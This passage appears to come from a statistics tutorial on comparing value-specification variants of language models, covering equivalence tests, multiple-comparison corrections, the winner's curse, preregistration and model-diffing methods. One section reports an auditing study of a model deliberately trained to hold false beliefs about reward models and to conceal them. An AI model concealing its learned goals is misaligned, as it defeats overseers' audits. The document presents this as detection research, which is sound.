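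Another approach breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If 10% of prompts pass a first level of severity, 10% of those pass a second and 10% of those pass a third, the final event has a probability of 0.1%. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this method to estimate how often models write extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the weights. The method requires a behaviour that varies by degree, so that the search can move from mild cases to severe ones. Their prompts came from an artificial distribution, and they state that the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. A developer who has a reason to care about those prompts can still use the results to compare two variants on them.

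These methods can also be biased. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared estimators on small models, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some often returned zero because they never found the event, while another tended to overestimate. Overestimates may be acceptable in a safety audit, but comparing two variants requires an estimator with the same bias for both. A developer can check this by testing the method on a milder behaviour that is common enough to measure directly.

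### No significant difference is not no difference

A non-significant result may mean that the variants are alike or that the study was too small. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compared a method called Simple-PAT with four others, using five seeds each, and found no significant difference in one noisy environment. A simulation based on those runs showed that, if the other methods' worst results were 1.5 times as bad as Simple-PAT's, five seeds would detect this only 33% of the time, compared with 69% for ten seeds and 84% for 15. When the study increased the number of seeds to 15, Simple-PAT differed significantly from all four methods, with p below 0.002. Adding seeds after a non-significant test raises the risk of a false positive, but these p-values are low enough to allow for that.

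To claim that two variants are alike, a developer needs an *equivalence test*. The developer first chooses a margin m, the largest difference it will ignore, and then runs two tests, each at the 5% level. One tests whether the true difference is above −m, and the other whether it is below +m. If both succeed, the developer can declare the variants equivalent within that margin. Both succeed exactly when the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m.

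*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared the perceived quality of audio adjusted by a small model and by a GPT-4o mini baseline. It set a margin of 0.25 points on a five-point scale, below which a difference would be too small to matter. The comparison passed because the 90% interval for the difference, 0.002 to 0.229, was inside the margin. The interval also excludes zero, so the two may well differ slightly.

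*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports one replication, with a sample of 33, that found an effect close to zero (−0.082 standard deviations). But the smallest margin that would have let it pass an equivalence test was 0.427 standard deviations, and the paper calls the result inconclusive. It adds that a margin calculated from the data only shows which effects the study can rule out. Declaring equivalence requires choosing the margin beforehand, since any result looks equivalent if the margin is wide enough.

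The paired comparison of A and B is inconclusive too. Its 90% interval runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points, which does not establish equivalence within 2 points, and the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. Such results are common. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 1,707 published comparisons between models and their compressed versions. With a 2-point margin, 69% of the comparisons in an older collection and 78% in a newer one showed neither equivalence nor a significant difference. None of the 16 published claims of equivalence that Singh audited had stated a numerical margin in advance.

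A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) tested models on puzzles in English and Korean, with an equivalence margin of 10 points. All 12 models that scored well enough to analyse were equivalent across the two languages, though four had significant differences of up to 4.8 points. A 10-point margin may suit a check on whether puzzles are about equally hard, but it would be too wide for a developer who cares about a 3-point difference.

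Equivalence usually takes more data than people expect. If the true difference is zero and the variants disagree on a share d of the items, 80% power requires

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × d / m².

If the models disagree on 13% of items and the margin is 2 points, the test needs about 2,780 items. Singh uses 0.84 in place of 1.28, which gives only 60% power because both one-sided tests have to succeed. For a claim about recipes with the same margin and an s_run of 2 points, the test would need about 18 runs per specification, even with perfect measurement.

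Two models with the same average accuracy can also behave differently. In 145 of Singh's comparisons the two models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right. A developer should compare results on individual items as well as the average before treating a revised specification as harmless.

### The cost of repeated training

Comparing two specifications with eight training runs each takes 16 runs. For a company's largest model, that could cost far more than the answer is worth, and it would delay a release. *Signal and Noise* (2025) acknowledges that varying the seed is too expensive for large models and proposes instead measuring how much the score varies among the last few checkpoints of a single run. This requires no extra training runs, but those checkpoints share a seed and nearly all their training, so the method could miss a difference that affects one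 whole run, such as a greater general willingness to comply.

Developers can run the comparison on a smaller model. Zhang and colleagues repeated only the half-billion-parameter version of their comparison. They trained two more seeds per method and reused the published runs, so the check took four new runs. Three seeds per method were enough because the gap between the methods was much larger than the spread between seeds. However, an effect may change with the model, as the advantage of explanations over subrules did in Li and colleagues' experiment. Even if a revision has a consistent effect on the small model, the developer still has to check the result on the large one.

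A company can also repeat only the last stage of training. If it introduces the value specification during fine-tuning, every run can start from the same checkpoint, and the expensive earlier stages happen once. Ginjala and colleagues did this with one GPU per run and still found large differences between seeds. Results from this approach apply only to the starting checkpoint, which is usually acceptable if the company is choosing a specification for that checkpoint. If the company also trains on documents about the specification at an earlier stage, it has to repeat that stage too.

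When even this requires too many resources, the remaining option is a narrower claim. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) used only one run per condition because of limited resources. It calls its comparisons descriptive and says that firm conclusions would need at least five seeds. A developer in the same position can make only the checkpoint claim, which may be enough to choose a model for release but doesn't establish whether the specification caused the difference.

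## Testing many behaviours and choosing among runs

A revised value specification may affect refusals, flattery, honesty and privacy all at once, and the developer may also have several checkpoints, wordings and judges to choose from. Each extra comparison raises the probability that at least one difference will appear through noise alone. A budget for one comparison doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the developer will test one behaviour and report whatever it finds.

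Suppose variants A and B are identical on 20 behaviours and the tests are independent. Each test has a 95% chance of staying above the 0.05 threshold, so the chance that at least one falls below it is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

If the developer then publishes only the test whose p-value fell below 0.05, readers will assume the risk of a false alarm was 5% when it was 64%.

### What belongs in a family

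A *family of tests* is all the comparisons from which a developer could have picked its reported finding. The *family-wise error rate* is the chance that at least one test in the family produces a false positive. *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* gives this rate as 1 − (1 − α)^k for k independent tests at threshold α, or about 40% for ten tests at 0.05.

A correction for multiple comparisons should include those the developer ran but didn't report, because leaving them out doesn't change how the developer arrived at the finding. Chandrahas applied this rule to a published table of nine models' MMLU scores. The correction covered all 36 pairwise comparisons implied by the ranking, although readers mostly look at the eight gaps between adjacent models. After correction, three of those eight gaps were not significant, though the published accuracies imply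 that each of the three would have been significant at the 0.05 level if tested alone.

Different analyses of the same behaviour can also form a family of tests. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* treats all the ways a researcher could have analysed one question as a multiple-testing problem in which only the smallest p-value is reported. A developer who tries three judges and two rules for excluding garbled answers has six possible p-values for a single behaviour.

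Deciding which tests belong in a family is partly a matter of judgement. The main experiment in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) tested seven models and treated each outcome as a separate family. Smaller families mean a weaker correction, so the developer should define them before seeing any p-values. A sensible rule is to use one family per claim. The family for the claim that B is more honest is every honesty test, while the family for the claim that B improved on at least one test is every test.

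### Two corrections on one table

The invented results below cover ten behaviours, ordered by p-value. Six p-values are below 0.05.

| Rank | Behaviour | B compared with A | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flattery | Better | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | Harmful compliance | Better | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | Overconfidence | Better | 0.016 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
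| 4 | Needless refusal | Worse | 0.019 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | Leaking private data | Worse | 0.034 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | Moralising | Better | 0.045 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | Political slant | Worse | 0.21 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | Hiding mistakes | Better | 0.38 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | Stereotyping | Better | 0.62 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | Ignoring instructions | Worse | 0.85 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

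The simplest correction, *Bonferroni's*, divides 0.05 by the number of tests and holds every p-value to 0.005. *Holm's correction* starts there but relaxes as it goes. With m tests, it compares the k-th smallest p-value with

α / (m − k + 1)

and stops at the first one that is too large. Here flattery passes (0.001 against 0.0050) and so does harmful compliance (0.004 against 0.0056). Overconfidence fails (0.016 against 0.0063), so the procedure stops and declares two differences.

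The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* works from the other end. It looks for the largest k at which the k-th smallest p-value is no greater than

αk / m

and declares that difference and all those ranked above it. Ranks 10 to 5 all fail. Needless refusal passes, with 0.019 against 0.020, so the procedure declares four differences. Overconfidence is among them even though its p-value is above its own threshold, because a result further down the table passed.

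Holm's correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, however the tests depend on one another. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of declared differences that are false, at or below 5% when the tests are independent and under some forms of positive dependence. This limit applies to the average over many studies, so the share of false differences among the four in this table could be higher.

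The choice of correction for multiple tests can determine whether a result counts as significant. *ProactBench* (2026) tested 36 correlations between benchmarks across 16 models. Six of these were between its measure of how well a model recovers from trouble and existing benchmarks, and three of the six were significant without correction. All three remained significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, but none did under Holm.

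Both procedures rely on valid p-values. In *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which tested methods on data with known planted effects, Benjamini-Hochberg found more of the effects than stricter corrections did, but a much smaller share of its findings were real. Unreliable p-values may be one reason. They are a serious problem when comparing specifications, because an item-level test leaves out run-to-run variation. Under the assumptions that produced a 24% false alarm rate when the developer trained twice on specification A, even a threshold of 0.005 would give a false alarm 9% of the time. Across ten independent behaviours, Holm's correction would then falsely find at least one difference between the two runs about 60% of the time, instead of 5%.

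### Matching the correction to the claim

A developer with one headline claim does not need to correct for multiple tests if it names the behaviour in advance. If it said before testing that B would flatter users less, it can report the p-value for flattery uncorrected, even if it also measured nine other behaviours. If it chose flattery after seeing the results, Holm's correction across all ten tests is appropriate, because a single false positive would make the whole claim false.

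Benjamini-Hochberg is usually better for an exploratory profile, which shows where behaviour may have changed, because a few false leads are tolerable if the developer will follow them up. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* used it when examining 31 languages. The paper also checked separately whether differences exceeded the variation between seeds, which is as important as the correction.

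Correction also requires a larger study. To keep 80% power for each of ten behaviours at a threshold of 0.005, a developer needs about 1.7 times as many items or training runs, so the seven runs per specification calculated earlier become 12. Splitting an existing test into more categories also makes differences harder to detect, because each category has fewer items. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, compared 22 optimised prompts with the original prompt on 4,991 questions and found 17 significant improvements in overall accuracy. When they divided the same answers into ten random groups and scored each prompt on its worst group, none of the improvements was significant.

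Parker and Weir (2022), in *Multiple secondary outcome analyses*, argue against correcting for multiple comparisons by default. Writing about clinical trials, they point out that the error rate of each individual comparison stays the same however many others researchers run, and that nobody should dismiss a strong effect just because it was one of many tested. This is a good argument when readers can see every result and interpret each one separately, but it doesn't help a reader who sees only the best one.

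### Why harms need a different rule

Correction reduces false positives but misses more real differences. That is reasonable when testing claimed improvements but can be dangerous when testing for harms. In the invented table, B leaks private data more often than A (p = 0.034), but neither procedure flags the difference. A test that would detect a certain harm 80% of the time at the 0.05 threshold would detect it only 50% of the time at 0.005. Adding more behaviours to the family would make the harm even easier to miss.

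Drug regulators have also had to decide whether to adjust for testing many outcomes. According to *Tree‐temporal scan statistics for safety signal detection in vaccine clinical trials*, an international guideline describes adjustment as useful for safety outcomes, even though missed harms are the greater concern. A European guideline treats significance tests on safety data as a way to flag possible problems and describes adjustment as counterproductive.

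The European approach suits a *regression check*, in which a developer looks for anything that a revision made worse. The developer can flag every behaviour that worsens with an uncorrected p-value below 0.05, then retest the flagged ones on new items and, if possible, new training runs. If nothing has changed, ten independent behaviours will produce at least one false flag about 22% of the time, so the extra work is manageable. The developer should apply the stricter threshold to improvements, because correcting for multiple tests only when looking for harms would make almost any revision look good.

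An absence of flags doesn't show that B is safe. To claim that B is no worse than A on any of ten behaviours, the developer has to rule out a decline larger than a stated margin on every one. The tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, because the developer can make the claim only if B passes all ten. But if B is as good as A and each independent test has 80% power, B will pass all ten only 11% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing all ten, each test needs about 98% power.

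### Comparing several models on one test

A developer may have four or six variants instead of two. Six variants make 15 pairs, and a test of every pair is a family like any other. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, proposes starting with a single joint test. The framework writes the score of model m on question i as

s = μ + α_m + δ_i + γ_im,

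where μ is the overall average, α_m is the model's effect, δ_i is the question's difficulty for all models and γ_im is the remaining noise. The joint test asks whether all the α_m could be zero. It divides the variation between models by the residual variation:

F = MS_model / MS_residual,

where MS stands for mean square, a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom. With K models and n questions, F has K − 1 and (n − 1)(K − 1) degrees of freedom. If F is significant, the developer compares pairs with a correction. *Tukey's test*, which is designed for all pairwise comparisons, works when every model has answered every question and the questions are unrelated. For grouped questions or missing answers, Mandujano Reyes recommends a mixed-effects model followed by Holm's or Bonferroni's correction.

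In a simulation with four equally good models and 400 shared questions, testing all six pairs without correcting for multiple comparisons produced at least one false positive 19% of the time. The rate was 5.2% for the joint test and 4.2% with the Bonferroni correction. Six independent tests would have given 26%, but pairs that share a model are not independent.

Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Their scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. The joint test gave p = 0.0005, compared with 0.013 for a version that ignored which answers belonged to the same question. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly without correction, and three did with it. One of those three was borderline, since a mixed-effects model gave it a p-value of 0.0034, just above the cutoff of 0.0033.

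The mixed-effects model is easy to get wrong. Mandujano Reyes's first attempt included a term for each subject area but none for individual questions, so it lost most of the benefit of pairing. Adding the missing term reduced the standard error of a difference from 1.57 points to 1.30.

For two models, the joint test is equivalent to the paired t-test, because F equals t². With more models, it tests once whether any of them differ, and it extends to grouped questions and missing answers. But it can't replace the corrected follow-up tests. If one of six models is clearly worse, F will be significant even when the other five are identical, and uncorrected comparisons among those five would again produce too many false positives. The basic version of the test also assumes equal residual noise for every pair of models, which may not hold when some variants share a base model and others don't.

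The framework also has no term for training runs, so it supports only a claim about the checkpoints tested. To compare four specifications with four runs each, a developer would have to add a random effect for each run and test the variation between specifications against the variation between runs. That test would have 3 degrees of freedom for specifications and 12 for runs, regardless of the number of questions.

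### Pooling related behaviours

A *hierarchical model* takes a different approach from correction. It assumes that the true effects on related behaviours resemble one another, and moves each estimate towards their average. The noisier an estimate is, the further it moves. If the true effects have mean μ and standard deviation τ, and one behaviour has a measured effect d with standard error s, the pooled estimate is

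w × d + (1 − w) × μ, with w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Suppose the specification improves ten behaviours by 1 point on average, τ is 1 point and s is 2 points. Then w is 0.2, and a measured improvement of 5 points is adjusted to 1.8. The adjustment is largest for extreme results, which are the most likely to be partly due to luck.

Pooling can also help when data are scarce. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example with three tasks, one of which has few questions. A bootstrap interval for the difference between two models ran from −5.9 to 1.0 points, so it included zero and missed a real difference. A hierarchical model could detect that difference by reducing the noise from the small task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) fitted statistical models with and without pooling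 across its five laboratory tasks and used cross-validation to choose between them.

The main objection to pooling is that it can hide an exception. In the example above, a measured *decline* of 5 points, which is 2.5 standard errors from zero, would shrink to a decline of 0.2. If nine behaviours improved and privacy really got worse, pooling would shrink the decline in privacy as though it were due to chance. A developer should therefore pool only behaviours that it has reason to think will move together, such as several measures of flattery, and publish the unpooled estimates too.

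Another objection is that τ is hard to estimate from only a few behaviours, so the prior may largely determine how far each result moves. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a joint model to nine benchmarks of AI agents because each has too few agent frameworks to analyse alone. It warns that the model's prior assumptions can produce an estimate even where no data connect the things being compared.

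Pooling also doesn't average out errors that the behaviours share. A seed that makes a checkpoint generally more compliant will affect many behaviours at once. With only one run per specification, that shift could look like a consistent effect of the specification.

### Reporting the best of several runs

Some families are hard to see because the developer never ran a formal test on the rejected options. It trained five checkpoints and kept the best, or tried several wordings or judges and kept the one that separated the variants most clearly. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected distance of the best run above the average depends on the number of runs:

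| Number of runs | Standard deviations above the average | Points, if the standard deviation is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |

A developer who compares the best of five runs on B with a single run on A should therefore expect B to score 2.3 points higher even if the specifications are equally good. Taking the best of five runs for both removes this bias only if the two recipes' scores vary equally. If B's runs had a standard deviation of 3 points and A's had 2, B would still score 1.2 points higher on average.

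Whether the best run's advantage is real depends on whether the claim is about the checkpoint or the recipe. Suppose the runs' true rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, and testing adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the best of five is on average 2.9 points above the mean. About 1.9 of those points are a real advantage of the checkpoint, which users will benefit from. The other point is testing luck and will disappear on new items. None of the 2.9 points is due to the recipe, so the next run should on average score 2.9 points lower.

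The part due to testing luck is called the *winner's curse*, and it also affects public rankings. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated it for SWE-bench Verified, which then had 173 entries. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks from the 500, allowing repeats, re-ranked the entries on each draw, and recorded how far the winner's score on the draw exceeded its score on the full test. After rescaling for the smaller number of tasks, they concluded that the leading score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the record in 2025 were smaller than that. They checked the method on 14 benchmarks by ranking entries on half the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 to 0.7 points.

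A similar calculation works for prompt wordings. Marchenko and Somov tested 36 alternative prompts for detecting toxic comments and scored each by its accuracy on the worst-served group. The best prompt gained 1.9 points. They then centred each prompt's gain on zero, so that no prompt was truly better, and repeatedly resampled the answers, recording the largest gain each time. These largest gains averaged 2.7 points, so chance alone would be expected to produce a larger gain than the best prompt achieved.

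Repeated selection on a small test can inflate scores much more. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had models rewrite their own instructions many times and keep any version that scored higher. With 16 test items, the final score exceeded accuracy on new items by 13 to 20 points, and with 256 items by 1 to 5. Shrinking each measured gain, much as a hierarchical model does, removed most of the exaggeration on average, but in individual settings the corrected gain was still off by up to 8.5 points.

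When to stop testing can also be a hidden choice, which *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* examines. Suppose a developer tests 100 items, checks the p-value and adds another 100 if it is above 0.05, up to a total of 500. With five chances to stop, the false positive rate is about 14%. The developer can instead fix the number of items in advance or use a *sequential test*, which remains valid whenever the developer stops. A sequential test has a higher threshold, roughly double in Kotawala's analysis.

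### Why significant effects look too large

Selecting results by statistical significance exaggerates effects even when there is only one test. If the true effect is 1 point and the standard error is 2, an estimate has to reach 1.96 × 2, or 3.9 points, in either direction to be significant. Every significant estimate is therefore at least 3.9 times the size of the true effect. Significant estimates average 4.8 points in size, and about one in eleven has the wrong sign. Only 8% of such studies would find anything significant, but those are the studies that people are most likely to publish.

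The running example has the same problem. With one training run per specification and s_run at 2 points, the standard error was 3.25 points. If B's true advantage were 3 points, the observed difference would have to be at least 6.4 points to be significant, more than twice the true value. Correcting for multiple tests makes the exaggeration worse because it raises the threshold. With a Bonferroni correction for ten behaviours, the threshold would be 9.1 points.

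Keeping whichever version scores better has a similar effect, even without a significance test. Hu and Tang work out the case of a change whose true harm equals the standard error. If both are 2 points, the change will look like an improvement 16% of the time, and in those cases it will appear to help by about 1 point on average. A developer who repeatedly revises a specification and keeps every apparent improvement could accumulate harmful revisions while recording steady progress.

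### Preregistration and fresh data

*Preregistration* means writing down a dated plan before collecting the results. For a comparison of two value specifications, the plan should name the main behaviour, the family of tests, the number of runs and items, the wordings, the judge, and the rules for stopping and for choosing a checkpoint. The developer then cannot choose these to suit the results, and readers can tell which tests belong to the family.

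Preregistration also records failed predictions. Marchenko and Somov made 18 predictions across five follow-up studies. Five held, nine failed and four held in part. One of the failures would have counted as a success if they had recalculated its threshold after seeing the data. Hu and Tang saw a model get worse in exploratory runs with three seeds, but the decline did not replicate in their preregistered test with eight seeds.

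A plan can allow some exploration. When Hu and Tang added four seeds to another experiment after seeing its results, they labelled the combined analysis exploratory. The extra runs were still informative, but the p-values from that analysis no longer had their usual meaning.

Preregistration can't fix a weak design. A biased judge is still biased, and one training run per specification still can't measure run-to-run variation. A small preregistered study will also exaggerate any effect that reaches significance, although publishing the result regardless of outcome keeps that exaggeration from distorting the wider literature.

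*Held-out confirmation* retests the chosen result on data that wasn't used to choose it. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 unused items. This removed the average bias, but a typical estimate was still off by about 6 points, so a confirmation set has to be large enough to detect the effect being measured. The set also loses its value if the developer keeps using it to make further choices.

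Yang Xu, Jiefu Zhang and colleagues (2026) study the selection process as well as its winner in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They freeze a shortlist of candidates and repeatedly split a separate pool of items in two, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score the result. The average score over many splits estimates how well the shortlist and selection rule would perform on new items.

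Held-out items are enough to test a claim about one checkpoint, but a claim about the training recipe needs new training runs, none of them discarded. Even then, the result may hold for only one base model. In Marchenko and Somov's study, four of the gains were significant on the model they used for selection. None of the four replicated on either of two other models, and some became significant losses.

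## Searching for differences nobody predicted

Every comparison so far has started from a named behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests, so it can only reveal differences somebody thought to look for. For example, a revised passage on honesty might make a model blunter with grieving users, which a test of harmful requests would not detect. *Model diffing* means looking for whatever differs between two models, without deciding in advance what that might be. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) suggests that diffing the April 2025 update to GPT-4o against its predecessor might have exposed the update's flattery before release.

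A search should consider many possible differences and tolerate false leads, whereas a test should examine a few claims and reject the false ones. Most mistakes in this area come from using a search as if it were a test.

### Level averages, changed answers

Two models can have the same average score and still differ on many items, because differences in opposite directions cancel. *Predictive churn* is the share of items on which two models give different outputs. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91%. If the better one corrects some of the other's errors and makes no new ones, churn is 1%. If the two never err on the same item, churn is 19%.

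Singh examined 1,707 comparisons of compressed models. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, but the median share of items that switched between right and wrong was 12%. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports a smaller effect in a compressed reward model (one that scores answers during training). The model's accuracy fell by a non-significant 0.34 points, while 3% of its decisions flipped. A flip can be harmful, but it can also be an improvement or make no practical difference.

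Like the flip rates for reworded prompts, churn needs a baseline. In the invented table, variants A and B disagree 65 times, only slightly more than the 58 disagreements expected between two sets of answers from A alone. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) sampled each item several times and counted only changes too large for sampling variation to explain. In two updates of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 21% and 28% of items changed reliably, some for the better and some for the worse. Asking each question only once missed 42% of the reliable changes.

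### Comparing whole distributions

A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of observations could have come from the same distribution. For language models, the null hypothesis is that any given answer to any given prompt is equally likely from either model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) built such a test in *Model Equality Testing* so that customers could check whether a company selling access to a model was running the published version.

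Their test measures the *maximum mean discrepancy*,

E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)],

where a and a′ are two answers from model A to the same prompt, b and b′ are two from model B, and the *kernel* k scores how similar two answers are. If the models are identical, A's answers resemble B's as much as they resemble one another, and the total is zero. A permutation test, this time shuffling answers instead of runs, gives the p-value.

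The kernel determines which differences the discrepancy measures. Suppose the kernel is 1 when a judge flags both answers as unwanted and 0 otherwise. The discrepancy is then the average over items of (p_A − p_B)², where p_A and p_B are the rates at which variants A and B give unwanted answers to an item. In the invented table, A is worse on 44 items and B on 14, which gives a discrepancy of 0.029. If each were worse on 29, their overall rates would be equal, but the discrepancy would still be 0.029 because squared differences can't cancel out.

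Gao and colleagues got the best results from a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same *token*, a word or piece of a word. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked models. Of the 31 commercial services they tested, 11 differed from the published models.

A significant result means that the distributions differ somewhere on the chosen prompts, but it doesn't identify the difference or show whether it matters. A non-significant result is only weak evidence that the models behave the same, because this kernel can miss some differences, and a harmful answer that appears once in a thousand tries would barely change the total. *DiFR* (2025) describes another way to test the same broad null hypothesis, by checking where the tested model's output ranks under a reference model. This requires the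 reference model's token probabilities, whereas the discrepancy requires only text.

The hypothesis that two fine-tuned variants behave identically is almost certainly false. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on a small set of programming examples. After only 42 training steps, their test detected the change more than half the time, using Wikipedia prompts unrelated to programming.

### When a classifier can tell the variants apart

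If a developer trains a classifier to recognise which variant wrote an answer, and it beats guessing on new answers, the two checkpoints write differently. This doesn't show that the revised specification changed behaviour, because two checkpoints trained on the same specification also write differently.

Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three models on identical data with different seeds. Each model continued the openings of a million web pages, and a classifier correctly identified which model had written each text 46.1% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. They then fine-tuned one base model three times on the same instructions, changing only the order of the examples, and a classifier still identified the source 40.3% of the time.

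With 10,000 test texts, the standard error of guessing is 0.47 points, so a result seven points above chance is nearly 15 standard errors above it. The p-value would be extremely small, but a developer who drew the usual inference from it would be wrong, because the models had the same training data and settings.

A much simpler classifier that only counted tokens scored 39.9%, so most of the difference lay in word frequencies. Suzuki and colleagues consider such differences unlikely to cause practical problems. But runs can also differ in ways that matter. Fraser and colleagues measured differences in harmfulness, and Chang and colleagues could identify a pretraining run from refusal patterns. Researchers with access to a model's internals can find identifying patterns there too. The method in *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) consistently distinguished models trained from different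 seeds.

The developer can fix the inference by doing several runs per specification. Four runs each give 28 pairs of checkpoints, 16 from different specifications and 12 from the same one. The developer computes the discrepancy for every pair and checks whether the average is higher for pairs from different specifications than for pairs from the same one. There are 35 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four, so if the real division gives the largest gap between the two averages, p is 1/35, or 0.029.

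Alternatively, the developer can train the classifier on three runs per specification and test it on the fourth. If the classifier fails on the new runs, it had learned to recognise particular checkpoints. Consistent success over enough runs supports the recipe claim, though the classifier may be relying on a difference as trivial as punctuation.

### Asking a language model what changed

To find out how two models differ, a developer needs a method that describes the differences. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods that use only the models' answers. Both started with a pair of models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

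In the language-model method, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair of answers and describes each difference between them, for instance that one is more verbose. A program removes the models' names, converts each description into numbers that represent its meaning, and groups similar descriptions. Gemini then summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers". Finally, the program restores the names and assigns the behaviour to the model named in most of the group's descriptions. It drops the group if that majority is below 65%.

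The other method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that translates a model's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as mathematical notation. A separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes every prompt and answer. The program finds the features that are active in many more of one model's answers than the other's, and Gemini turns them into hypotheses.

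Kempf and colleagues tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. A judge saw both models' answers in random order and chose the one that fitted the hypothesis better, or neither, without knowing which model was predicted to fit it better. They did this for three pairs of models: Qwen-2.5-7B and a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice, Gemma-2-9b and a copy trained to assume that the user is a woman, and two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

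| Metric | What it measures | Language-model method | Autoencoder method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the judge picks the predicted model, when the behaviour appears | Above 87% on Qwen and Gemma, 63% on Gemini | Above 87% on Qwen and Gemma, 72% on Gemini |
| Frequency | Share of new prompts on which the behaviour appears | Broadly similar; 48% on Gemma | Broadly similar; 61% on Gemma |
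| Interestingness | Average rating by three models, from 1 to 5 | Between 1.8 and 2.7 | Between 1.8 and 2.7 |
| Abstraction | Rating from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (broad tendencies) | 3.8 to 4.3 | 2.4 to 3.5 |
| Acceptance rate | Share of hypotheses the judge accepts on the original 1,000 prompts | Usually higher | Usually lower |

Neither method was clearly better overall. For the newer Gemini release, the language-model method produced the description "uses tables", while the autoencoder method identified the characters used to draw them. A direct count confirmed the difference, with tables in 0.7% of the older release's answers and 13.9% of the newer one's.

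Frequency f and accuracy acc combine into the net difference between the models:

f × (2 × acc − 1).

A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always points to the predicted model has a net difference of 10 points. A behaviour that appears on every prompt and points to the predicted model 55% of the time has the same net difference. Over 500 prompts, the first gives a split of 50 to 0, which chance would almost never produce. The second gives a split of 275 to 225, with a p-value of 0.025. Reporting only the net difference would hide this distinction.

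Both methods correctly reported that the fine-tuned Gemma gave shorter and more repetitive answers, but they missed the one change that fine-tuning was meant to make, which was making the model assume that the user is a woman. They missed it because the prompts rarely brought it out. Kempf and colleagues found that only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to eliciting the assumption. Even on those, the fine-tuned model made it less than 7% of the time, which was not significantly different from the original model's rate.

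### Comparing probabilities and internal features

Before choosing each token, a model computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token it could choose. Fine-tuning can raise a token's logit, but not enough for the token to appear in the text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) looks for these shifts by running the original and the fine-tuned model over the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each position it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then ranks tokens by how often they were listed.

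They tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, then trained again to conceal them. The top tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. "Kotlin", a programming language from one belief, made the list at 14.9% of positions, and "chocolate", from a belief about recipes, at 12.5%. For a model trained on a constitution that expressed a love of mathematics, the top token was the Spanish word *matemática*, at 84.6% of positions.

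The figure of a third overstates what an auditor would find, because the researchers matched tokens to an existing list of the model's beliefs. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would still have to work out that the model expects higher scores for recipes containing it. Words such as "for" and "in" also appeared among the listed tokens at more than 7% of positions. In another model, one group of tokens consisted almost entirely of capitalised fragments, which came from the headings in its training documents. Two specifications could therefore produce different token lists because the generator formatted their documents differently. Still, the method is quick, and it suits variants of one base model because they divide text into the same tokens.

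Kempf and colleagues also tried comparing the probabilities two Gemini releases gave to tokens. They sampled continuations from the tokens where the probabilities differed most. The differences they found were mostly in formatting, such as whether equations were enclosed in single or double dollar signs.

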